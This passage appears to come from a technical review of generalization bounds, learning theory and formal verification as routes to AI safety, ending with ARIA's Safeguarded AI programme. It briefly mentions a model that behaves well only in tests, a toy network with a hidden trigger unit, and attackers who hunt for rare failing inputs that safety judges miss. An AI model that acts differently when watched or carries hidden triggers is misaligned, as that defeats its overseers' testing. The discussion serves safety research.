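This formula is a special case of PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The general version starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over models that doesn't depend on the data, and training produces a second distribution, the posterior. The KL divergence from the prior to the posterior replaces L · ln 2. It equals L · ln 2 if the posterior is a single model to which the prior gave probability 2^(−L). *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) builds on a related theorem in which the description only has to determine the label of every example, given the unlabelled examples, and doesn't have to specify the weights.

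Older bounds were vacuous for deep networks because they measured the flexibility of a whole architecture. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* that the same architecture can fit randomly labelled data, so some settings of its weights fit the training examples perfectly and get everything else wrong. A bound that treats all settings alike has to allow for those. PAC-Bayes bounds can instead favour simple models in advance. Dziugaite and Roy used one in 2017 to get an informative bound for a network with many more weights than training examples, and Zhou and colleagues did the same for large image classifiers in 2018 by compressing them.

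### Bounds for language models

Language models raised two further problems for Lotfi and colleagues. The tokens in a text depend on each other, so the researchers counted each document as one example, which left far fewer examples. The usual loss, −log₂ of the probability given to the correct token, also has no upper limit. To limit it, they mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of random guessing. With a vocabulary of V tokens, no token gets a probability below α/V, so the loss can't exceed log₂(V/α).

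They also needed a very short description of each model, so they trained GPT-2 models by adjusting only a small set of numbers, from which fixed random matrices generate the changes to the weights. For GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, they proved that the loss on new documents is at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. This means the model gives the correct token a typical probability of at least 1 in 4,500, compared with 1 in 50,000 for guessing. For an ordinary GPT-2 small, the bound was a useless 70.76 bits.

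The guarantee covered the compressed model, which was too poor for practical use. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model, and it often wrote ungrammatical text.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, got informative bounds for models that people use. Their theorem counts tokens instead of documents as data points. It allows each token to depend on the earlier ones, and bounds the average loss on next tokens redrawn in the same contexts. With up to 1.2 trillion tokens of data, rounding the trained weights to a few bits each was enough compression to get these bounds.

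| Model | What counts as an example | Proved loss (bits per token) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, specially trained | document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 849 million weights, specially trained | document | 12.01 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, rounded | token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, rounded to 2 bits | token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-13B, rounded to 2 bits | token | 4.51 | 14.97 |
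| LLaMA2-70B, rounded to 2 bits | token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The largest LLaMA model has the worst bound of the three, although it fits the data best. At 2 bits per weight, it takes about 140 billion bits to describe, ten times as many as the 7-billion-parameter model. The penalty in the bound grows with the square root of this description length, so it is roughly three times as large for the largest model.

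The token-level theorem also guarantees less than the document-level one. It covers new continuations of contexts in the data, but not new contexts, which chatbots receive all the time. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the quantity they bound closely tracks performance on other tasks. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, its correlation with accuracy was about 98 per cent. That correlation makes the bound more interesting, but doesn't extend the guarantee to new contexts.

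*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bound by using the fact that a good model's loss varies little around its expected value. The main term of the penalty added to the training loss is C · ln V, where C is the description length per training token and V is the vocabulary size. Compute-optimal models, which make the best use of a fixed training budget, have about 20 training tokens per weight. At 3 bits per weight, C is about 1/9, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 the main term is about 1.2 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). Smaller terms bring the penalty to 1.8. The training loss is around 2, so the bound on the loss is about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing.

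That is informative, but a gap of 1.8 nats would mean the model gives correct new tokens about a sixth of the probability it gives correct training tokens. Measured gaps are tiny. Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights, but dropped the largest because it performed poorly after rounding.

Rounding can compress a network only so far, because every weight takes some bits even if it stores almost nothing. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training process instead of the weights. A student model generates random batches of text, and a teacher model trained on real data selects the batch the student trains on. Anyone with the starting student, the random seed and the list of selections can rebuild the finished student exactly. Each selection takes roughly as many bits to record as the KL divergence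 between teacher and student, so the list stays short when the two nearly agree.

For compute-optimal models of up to about a billion weights, this takes around 1 bit per weight. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from 4-bit rounding, even on the generous assumption that rounding does no damage. The number of bits per weight also falls as models grow, so the bound gets tighter with size. However, the bound applies to the student and not to the teacher, so a company with a finished model would have to train a copy this way and use the copy. Producing the list would also take an impractical amount of computation, but the theorem requires only that a short description exists.

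Testing a finished model on held-out text gives a much tighter estimate of how well it predicts new text than these bounds do. The stronger case for the bounds is that they help to explain why models with billions of weights don't simply memorise their training data. That explanation is incomplete, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, because they can't say why training finds models with such short descriptions. That question is closer to singular learning theory.

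### Fine-tuned models and AI judges

Fine-tuning gives tighter bounds because the base model exists before anyone draws the sample, so only the change to the model needs a description. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this to models that learn from automatically checked answers to problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

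Their theorem has to account for randomness in the answers as well as in the prompts. One exact way to sample a token is to add independent noise from a fixed distribution to every logit and choose the token with the largest total. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt and the noise, so the usual argument applies. To shorten the description, they first fine-tune a teacher in the ordinary way and then train a student with very few adjustable numbers. The students keep 84 to 97 per cent of the teachers' accuracy, and the guaranteed accuracy is within 6 to 11 per cent of the students' actual accuracy.

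Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, do the same for models that decide whether a chatbot's answer is safe. They fine-tuned five such judges with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. For one of the 8-billion-weight models, the smallest fine-tuning change takes 80 bits to describe. On the largest dataset, with about 300,000 labelled examples, they proved at 95 per cent confidence that the judges are wrong on at most 17 to 23 per cent of examples, depending on the model. Ordinary fine-tuning produced judges whose test error was 2 to 7 percentage points lower, but their changes took at least 800,000 bits to describe and the bound on their error was 100 per cent.

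These bounds require the base model to be independent of the sample. If the base model's training data included the test questions, the description of the later change would leave out part of what the model had learned from them, and the theorem would not apply. The bounds also treat the dataset's labels as correct about what is harmful.

A judge that may be wrong about 17 per cent of answers makes it hard to prove that harm is rare. Suppose it flags none of 10,000 answers, which limits the rate of flagged answers to 5.3 in 10,000. Its mistakes could still include every harmful answer, so the proven limit on the rate of harmful answers is about 17 per cent.

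The judge's miss rate, the share of harmful answers it fails to flag, is much more useful. If the judge misses at most 17 per cent of harmful answers, it flags at least 83 per cent, so the rate of harm is at most 5.3/0.83, or 6.4 in 10,000. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson method to bound a similar quantity, the share of malicious inputs that a judge misses. If a judge catches all of 500 malicious inputs, its miss rate is below 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the 500 must be independent draws from the malicious inputs that the judge will receive in use, and attackers can invent new ones.

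### When the inputs change

Repeated or related tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. If the 10,000 runs consist of 100 runs on each of 100 prompts, and the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, the engineers have only 100 independent results. The limit on the failure rate across prompts then rises from 5.3 in 10,000 to about 5 per cent.

The source of the inputs also has to stay the same. Lamb and colleagues' bound holds only while the chatbot keeps the same weights, sampling method and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and receives the same distribution of prompts. If any of these changes, someone has to compute a new bound. If just 1 per cent of future inputs are of a kind the sample never included, the model might fail on all of them, so the limit rises from 5.3 to about 105 in 10,000.

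Attackers look for the inputs that a random sample is likely to miss. A model that fails on one input in ten million will almost certainly pass 10,000 random tests, but someone who finds a failing input can send it repeatedly or publish it. Less skilled users can keep resubmitting the same prompt. If a fixed prompt yields a harmful answer with probability 5.3 in 10,000, someone who submits it 1,300 times has about an even chance of getting one.

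A model can also change its own inputs, as when an AI agent edits files or sends messages that affect what it reads next. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee covers this if the environment responds in a fixed way, or if its randomness comes from a distribution that doesn't change. A whole episode then counts as one draw. The guarantee excludes live online tools and environments that change after training. An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next creates a further difficulty, because its later episodes depend on earlier ones.

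ARC worries about a model that behaves well only in tests. Such a model breaks the same assumption, so even 5.3 million runs without a failure bound only its failure rate in tests.

When developers notice a change, they can draw a new sample. Zhu and colleagues show that the formula then no longer includes the description length, since nobody used the new examples to choose the model. With 10,000 labelled examples from the new source, the penalty is about 1.5 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence. But labelling takes time, so developers can't get a valid bound this way if the inputs change faster than they can sample and label them.

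## The case for laws of training and of typical networks

Generalization bounds get tighter when training finds a model with a short description, but they don't explain why training finds one. Some researchers look for the reason in training itself, using a method from physics. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, predicts a gas's pressure from its volume, temperature and amount without following 10^23 separate molecules, because their individual motions average out. A network with billions of weights might obey similar laws.

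In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) predict that such laws will grow into a science called learning mechanics. It would describe totals and averages, such as the loss on new data. They value accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. They are hopeful partly because researchers know the equation for every update and can record every weight at every step, which leaves complexity as the only obstacle.

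They cite five kinds of evidence:

- Some simplified networks have exact solutions.
- Networks become easier to describe as their width or depth approaches infinity.
- Simple formulas fit some aggregate measurements of real networks, such as the loss on new data.
- Theorists can work out how the settings that developers choose before training, such as the size of each update (the learning rate), should change with the size of the network.
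- Networks with different designs and training data often develop similar internal representations.

### A network whose training has an exact solution

A deep linear network is an MLP without activation functions. A product of matrices is another matrix, so such a network can't compute |x1 − x2|. Its training is still nonlinear, because the weights of different layers multiply each other. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved the training dynamics of networks with one hidden layer.

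They divide the task into modes. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the starting weights line up with the modes. The modes then never interact, and each behaves like a chain of two weights, a into the hidden layer and b out of it. The chain multiplies its input by ab, so training has to bring ab to s. With very small steps, gradient descent on the squared error follows these equations, where τ sets the time scale:

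τ · da/dt = b(s − ab), τ · db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other weight, so if both start near zero, both start slowly. If they start equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys

τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the equation for S-shaped growth. From a starting value u0, its solution is

u(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u0)

The time it takes to learn a mode is therefore roughly proportional to 1/s. For example, with u0 = 0.001 and τ = 1, a network learning two modes of strengths 3 and 1 has learned 98 per cent of the strong mode and 5 per cent of the weak one by time 2. It has learned half of the weak mode by about time 3.5 and 96 per cent by time 5. The total squared error drops from 10 to 0.9 by time 2, falls more slowly for a while, and then approaches zero. A linear network with no hidden layer would learn the same fraction of both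 modes at every moment, so the strong mode is learned first because of the hidden layer.

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on a task with 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features. The formula was a reasonable approximation even for linear networks that started from small random weights, without the special alignment. Networks with tanh, a smooth nonlinear activation function, learned the modes on a similar schedule, though they caution that this probably depends on the task. They also show that if the hidden layer is too narrow for every mode, the network learns only the strongest ones. This partly explains why training finds simple models. The network learns the strongest patterns first, so if training stops early, it has learned little else.

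### Infinitely wide networks

The output of a network with one hidden layer of N units can be written as the sum of the units' contributions multiplied by a scale factor. Theorists have found that the network's behaviour for very large N depends on that factor.

If the factor is 1/√N, the units hardly change during training. With 10,000 units, the output changes by 1 when each contribution changes by only 0.01, since 10,000 × 0.01 / 100 = 1. As N grows, the necessary change in each contribution shrinks towards zero, and the output becomes a linear function of the weights. Theorists can then calculate the whole course of training and the expected error on new data. But a network whose units don't change learns no new features, and these calculations often overestimate how much data real networks need.

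If the factor is 1/N, each contribution has to change by about 1, so the units adapt to the data. Theorists then track the distribution of the units, much as physicists track the distribution of molecular speeds in a gas. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the output multiplier is small, the 200 units turn until they cluster around the directions of the three. When it is 300 times larger, they barely move, although the loss still falls.

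The theory of wide networks has produced the field's clearest successful prediction. Developers find a good learning rate by trial and error, which takes a lot of computing for a large model. In the standard set-up, the best rate falls as networks get wider, so a rate tuned on a narrow model is too high for a wide one. Greg Yang and colleagues calculated how the starting weights and learning rates must scale with width for an infinitely wide network to keep learning features. With this scaling, called μP, the best learning rate should stop depending on width once networks are wide enough. When they used μP to train transformers of several widths on text, the best rate stayed nearly constant. Developers can therefore tune a narrow model and use the same learning rate for a wide one. The theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at the finite widths used in practice.

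Many theorists believe that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, as a weather model's grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has made it precise or proved it. They say that a general benefit of finite size would refute it, if developers couldn't get that benefit in any other way.

### Laws found by measurement

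Some laws of deep learning describe how networks behave without explaining why, as Kepler's laws described the orbits of the planets before Newton explained them. The best known are scaling laws. Within a family of architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power of the amount of computation, the amount of training data and the size of the network. If the loss were proportional to C^(−0.1), where C is the computation, each tenfold increase in C would multiply the loss by 0.79. A developer who had measured this relationship on small models could extrapolate from it to forecast a large model's loss before training it. No theory can yet reliably predict the exponent from the data and the architecture.

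Theory explains more about sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction. On a parabola with curvature k, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηk. If η is 0.1, a curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it, while a curvature of 21 gives −1.1, so each step lands farther away. The boundary is at k = 2/η, which is 20 in this example. In experiments that Simon and colleagues describe, three kinds of network learned to classify small photographs, using the full dataset for every step. At each learning rate, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there. Theorists later explained that training doesn't diverge at that point because the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions.

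Laws like these are more useful if they carry over from one network to another. Image generators with two very different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models. The second finding is less certain because the apparent convergence depends on how researchers measure similarity.

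### Objections to learning mechanics

Theorists have studied neural networks for decades without finding such a theory. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. Some critics also object that the solvable cases are far too primitive to explain a language model. Defenders reply that a theory of one part can be useful without a theory of the whole, as the scaling of learning rates shows.

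Some critics think that high-level behaviour matters more than the details of training, or that researchers need a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues want research on all three. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. Others expect AI to understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues think breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI, and that anyone who oversees AI will need a theory that people can follow.

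*Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that last reply the weakest. The reviewer finds the argument that some theory will exist stronger than the argument that it will be useful, because most results so far explain what experimenters already knew. The reviewer considers μP an exception, but says that even μP can be found through experiments or simple toy models. Days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the same reviewer partly withdrew this criticism after learning that μP came out of years of cumulative work with predictions that experiments had confirmed.

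The review's most serious objection still applies despite the recantation. Learning mechanics doesn't try to find the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit that network. Simon and colleagues would probably accept this description, since they leave individual mechanisms to interpretability researchers. They hope to help those researchers by working out when their assumptions hold, such as the assumption that each feature affects only a small part of the network.

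### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which approaches training through Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting of the weights, raises the probability of those that predict the data well, and averages the predictions of all the settings rather than choosing one.

Many settings of the weights produce exactly the same output probabilities, as with rescaling the toy network's weights. A solution whose weights can change in more ways without altering these probabilities takes up more of the space of weights, so the learner assigns it more probability from the start.

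The chain of two weights from the linear network shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the correct strength is 0, so the squared error is (ab)². The error is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, and these settings form a cross. If a and b each range from −1 to 1, about 5.6 per cent of the square has an error below 0.0001. If the error were a² + b² instead, it would be zero at only one setting, and about 0.008 per cent of the square would have an error below 0.0001.

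The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly this share shrinks as the permitted error ε gets smaller. Apart from logarithms, the share is proportional to ε^λ. Dividing ε by 100 shrinks the share 100-fold for a² + b², where λ is 1, but only about sevenfold for (ab)², where λ is 1/2. In classical statistics, λ is always half the number of weights, but extra freedom lowers it. In the interview with Filan, Murfet gives the example of a loss with ten weights that is a sum of only eight squares, so λ is 4 instead of 5.

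Watanabe proved a formula for the "free energy" F, a name from physics. Here it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to all n training examples. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets it out as

F = n·L + λ · ln n − (m − 1) · ln ln n + smaller terms

L is the average training loss at the best weights, and m is a whole number that also depends on the shape of the set of perfect settings. The coefficient λ also governs errors on new data. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the main term of the Bayesian generalization error as λ/n. With a million weights and 10 million examples, the classical value of λ would give an error of 0.05 nats per example. If degeneracy lowered λ to 1,000, the error would be 0.0001. A network can therefore predict well with far more weights than would be advisable under classical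 statistics.

The formula also predicts sudden changes as data accumulates. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 2, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 10. Ignoring the smaller terms, the simple solution has the lower free energy until about 7,100 examples, when the learner's probability shifts to the complex one. Murfet and collaborators looked for similar changes while training a transformer with about three million weights. They found four or five stages, mostly invisible in the loss curve.

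That experiment used ordinary training, which follows a single path through the weights and isn't Bayesian. Murfet says nobody has rigorously justified the step from one to the other. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks mathematicians to work out which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the data.

Real networks may also never see enough data for the formula to apply. In *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*, Dmitry Vaintrob studies a small tanh network that learns to output zero for every input. The value of λ that fits the network's behaviour keeps rising as the data grows, and would reach its theoretical limit only with an amount of data roughly exponential in the size of the network. With realistic amounts, the network generalizes much better than the limit implies. Readers pointed out that the post gave the wrong limit, and Vaintrob agreed but maintains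 that the main point still holds.

The theorems also have technical conditions. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) lists as conditions that the examples are independent and come from one source, and that the model is analytic, meaning that power series describe it everywhere. ReLU is not analytic because it has a corner at zero. Researchers can still measure an effective λ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* introduces an estimator of λ at a network's own weights and applies it to linear networks with up to 100 million weights, as well as to image models and transformers.

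### A bound for unfamiliar inputs

Watanabe's formulas assume that new data comes from the same source as the training data. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) proves a bound without that assumption.

A Bayesian learner predicts a series of yes-or-no labels and sees the right answer after each one. At the start, it gives equal probability to every setting of the weights in a finite box. Pick any setting w* and any tolerance ε. After N predictions, the learner's expected total loss in bits satisfies

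loss of the learner ≤ loss of w* + C + Nε

Here 2^(−C) is the share of the box whose settings agree with w* on every possible input, to within ε in the logarithm of each probability. The learner's probability for the whole series of labels is an average over the box. Each setting in that share gives the series at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives it. The average is therefore at least 2^(−C − Nε) times that probability, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

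This argument assumes nothing about where the inputs come from, so the bound would still hold if a learner started with photographs of animals outdoors and moved to photographs of animals indoors. But the bound is useful only if a single w* predicts well on both kinds of photograph.

Suppose w* is always right, C is 1,000 bits, ε is 0.001 and N is 100,000. The learner's total loss is then at most 1,100 bits, or 0.011 bits per prediction. But the bound limits only the total, not how the loss is spread. The learner could be nearly perfect on most inputs and lose 11 bits on each of 100 unusual ones, giving the right label a probability of 1 in 2,048 each time.

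The bound also covers a learner that averages over all settings and keeps learning from new labels, whereas a deployed network usually has one fixed setting. C may be very large. Agreeing with w* on every input is harder than agreeing on average, so C should be at least as large as the corresponding quantity in singular learning theory, although Bushnaq guesses that it would be smaller. Estimating C for a real network remains an open problem.

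### Bridges and cracks

In *Statistical localization in disordered systems, and dreaming of more realistic interpretability endpoints*, Vaintrob also makes a general case against those who think interpretability can make AI safe only if it leads to a mathematical proof that a model's behaviour is safe. Vaintrob argues that nobody asks a bridge expert to model every particle, and nobody models the whole sun to show that it will rise tomorrow.

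Vaintrob then looks in physics for something that could serve the same purpose for networks. In some disordered materials, physicists can show that distant details have almost no effect on what happens at one spot, except through a few summary quantities. If networks had this property, researchers could use a handful of local circuits to explain how a model completes a sentence, and would have a better idea of where deception could occur. Vaintrob calls the post "half fever dream" and doesn't believe in the specific model it describes.

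The comparison shows that people can reasonably trust something without a proof that covers every particle. But besides using general laws, bridge engineers test samples of the steel, leave a margin for error and inspect the finished bridge for cracks. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* points out that a great many physical systems behave like a gas whatever their details, but fatigue and fracture can depend on the particular sample.

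A rare failure in a network is more like a fracture, as a small change to the toy network shows. The change adds a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.999), with an output weight of 10,000. With both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the new unit is active for one input in two million. The average of y rises from 0.333333 to 0.333335, a difference unlikely to show up in any measurement of average behaviour. But at the input (1, 0), A's probability jumps from 0.5 to 0.99995. The two networks have practically the same average loss, so a law about average loss can't be used to distinguish them.

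A defender of learning mechanics could reply that ordinary training would almost never produce such a unit. If theorists could establish that, it would be good evidence about a network that nobody had tampered with and whose data didn't reward the odd behaviour, but much weaker evidence about a network with a deliberately hidden trigger. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. Cumulant propagation also works best for wide, typical networks, but it starts from the specific network's weights, so its input would at least include the extra unit.

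## The case that the right property cannot be written down

All the approaches so far require someone to first define what counts as a failure. This is easy for the toy network. The claim "A is never more likely than B when both inputs lie between 0 and 1" specifies a set of inputs, a quantity that the network computes, and a limit on that quantity. Some sceptics accept that mathematicians can prove such claims about a trained network, but doubt that the proofs improve safety much, because the properties people care about concern the world, which nobody has fully described in equations.

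### Two properties compared

A typical claim for a verifier to check is that a classifier gives one particular photograph the same label as long as no pixel value changes by more than 1/255. The verifier may fail to prove this, but the inputs and the condition are exact, so everyone can agree on what a proof would show.

The claim that a chatbot never helps anyone cause serious harm is hard to write down, starting with the set of inputs it covers. The set of all possible prompts is precise, but it includes prompts that attackers have built to defeat the model, so the claim is probably false for that set and no verifier can prove it. The set of prompts that people will really send is closer to what a developer wants, but nobody can write it as a formula.

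Harm is no easier to define. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for formal guarantees but concedes that harm is a vague term and that people disagree about borderline cases. For example, even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

The most serious difficulty is that an answer's effects depend on circumstances outside the network. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The answer prevents an accident in one home and helps a poisoner in another. The prompt, the weights and the answer are the same in both homes, so no formula about the network's inputs and outputs can distinguish the two cases. As Dalrymple and colleagues put it, people often want to verify how inputs relate to outcomes, but without a model of the world they can verify only how inputs relate to outputs.

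Researchers can replace harm with something easier to measure, as Nazeri and colleagues did with their forbidden terms. Such a substitute may track harm well in ordinary use but fail once a capable system optimises for it. Researchers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from the weights. Developers can also learn a measure of what people want from people's choices, but most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit many different measures equally well.

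The same objection applies to ARC's plan. An explanation that predicted every output of a model would still not identify which outputs serve people's purposes. To judge whether an employee has done what a manager wanted, you need to know what the request was for, whether the manager was mistaken, and whether circumstances had changed. Much of this information is not in the employee's head, just as the corresponding facts about a chatbot's user are not in the chatbot's weights. But the objection does not apply to some narrower properties. A developer can state precisely that a system must not read certain files, or must not delete anything without confirmation.

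### Five limits on proofs about the world

Sceptics point to five limits on what formal verification can do for AI safety in the near term.

Proofs cover symbols, not physical things. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to guarantee that the landing software for the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021, would not fail because of bugs in its own code. The guarantee didn't cover the landing itself, or a short circuit in the computer. By one analysis, software faults make up only about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods on parts of their software, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

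Many of the dangers that worry people most are also too complex to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, someone would have to predict its effects over years on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen because it was unusually simple.

Even a perfect model needs data about the starting state. Google researchers spent years mapping about one millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

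The fourth limit is on how much AI can help. Sceptics expected AI to get better at finding proofs, but saw little sign that it would soon supply the models and measurements that a proof about the world has to start from. AI has since progressed much faster than most people expected, especially in mathematics and software, so this limit is the most likely to become outdated. But even if a system can prove any theorem about a model of the body, its proofs apply to real bodies only if the model is accurate.

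Finally, someone has to check that the proof applies to the machine being used. A buyer can't easily confirm that every transistor matches the design, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't see which weights it runs on.

These limits count most against the broadest promises. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) wrote in *Provably safe systems* that the behaviour of "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Supporters of this view say that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have precise models based on them. Critics answer that engineers choose their approximations by experiment, and that nobody could have worked out how water freezes under pressure from the basic laws alone. The dispute matters less than it seems to because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, even perfect physics would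 not tell anyone whether a molecule is toxic. That depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

These limits are a weaker objection to narrow guarantees. Supporters complain that critics attack a proposal to prove DNA harmless in general, when Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. People can write down a list of forbidden sequences, but it won't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody thought to include.

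### Moving the problem

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a related case. The speaker, Hatfield-Dodds, maintains Hypothesis, a library that about a million developers use to test Python programs. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

The talk distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification that describes them, the program that implements the specification, and reality. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification captures what people wanted or that reality matches the program's assumptions.

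Hatfield-Dodds then takes on three hopes, one of which is to verify the weights directly. Hatfield-Dodds dismisses it because even a small language model has billions of weights, and because proofs about real numbers are irrelevant to a computer that rounds. This is too strong. Size alone doesn't rule out verification, since α,β-CROWN settles claims about small regions for a network with 138 million weights, and rounding mostly threatens claims that hold by a tiny margin. The objection does hold for language models, since nobody has a worst-case proof of anything that matters about them.

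Another hope is to prove that a system is safe relative to a model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk that this only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather that effort went into asking directly what could go wrong and why.

The last proposal is to have AI write verified software and use that software in place of general AI. Hatfield-Dodds supports writing the software but doubts that it can replace machine learning where machine learning works best. AI that only gives advice would not stay that way either, because someone can add a few lines of code that repeatedly prompt it for the best next action and carry out the answer.

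### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that a proof about the world needs a model of the world, and they build their framework around it. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the model, or at least a reliable limit on the probability that it doesn't.

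For a self-driving car, the world model covers other vehicles, pedestrians, weather and the car's own parts. The specification is a ranked set of driving rules. While the car drives, a monitor checks whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a simpler backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of rules.

A specification can be easier to write when it refers to the world outside the network. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so nobody can fully specify a network that detects pedestrians. "The car does not hit anyone" is much easier to state, given a model that contains people and cars. The claim about a photograph's pixels needs no world model, since it holds whatever the world is like.

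The framework also doesn't require anyone to understand the network. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that even an inscrutable AI should have to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. A short, trusted program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. The proof is about the action and doesn't involve the network's weights. Where this works, it avoids the question of whether mathematics can capture the network's behaviour.

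All such guarantees are relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, a guarantee over 1,000 steps holds with probability at least 99.9 per cent. If ε is one in a thousand, that bound falls to 37 per cent. The value of ε is a claim about the world, so it has to come from evidence rather than proof.

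They have three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Third, an AI that could carry out elaborate plans against humanity would need an accurate picture of the world, which suggests that accurate models are possible.

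The last answer is the weakest. A guarantee has to cover every route to harm, while a plan needs only one route that works. A verifier also cannot use an accurate model inside an AI if nobody can extract it or trust it. People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest listing a range of things a person might do and proving safety for all of them. That could work for a pedestrian, whose speed is limited. But a list of what people might do with a chatbot's answer would have to include terrible uses of almost any useful information, so hardly any answer could be proved safe.

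### Where the funded work stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run the largest test of these ideas described here, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks it.

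The plan has since changed. ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for a team to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving so quickly that they would probably gain most of the needed skills anyway. ARIA then dropped the next round of funding for physical applications. According to the programme's home page, *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

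The current plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, dates from May 2026. In it, Ammann, who had taken over as director, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The £18 million now goes to open-source tools that let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. Applications start with cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team will then attack. When ARIA last updated its page on the programme, it had not announced the winners of the first round.

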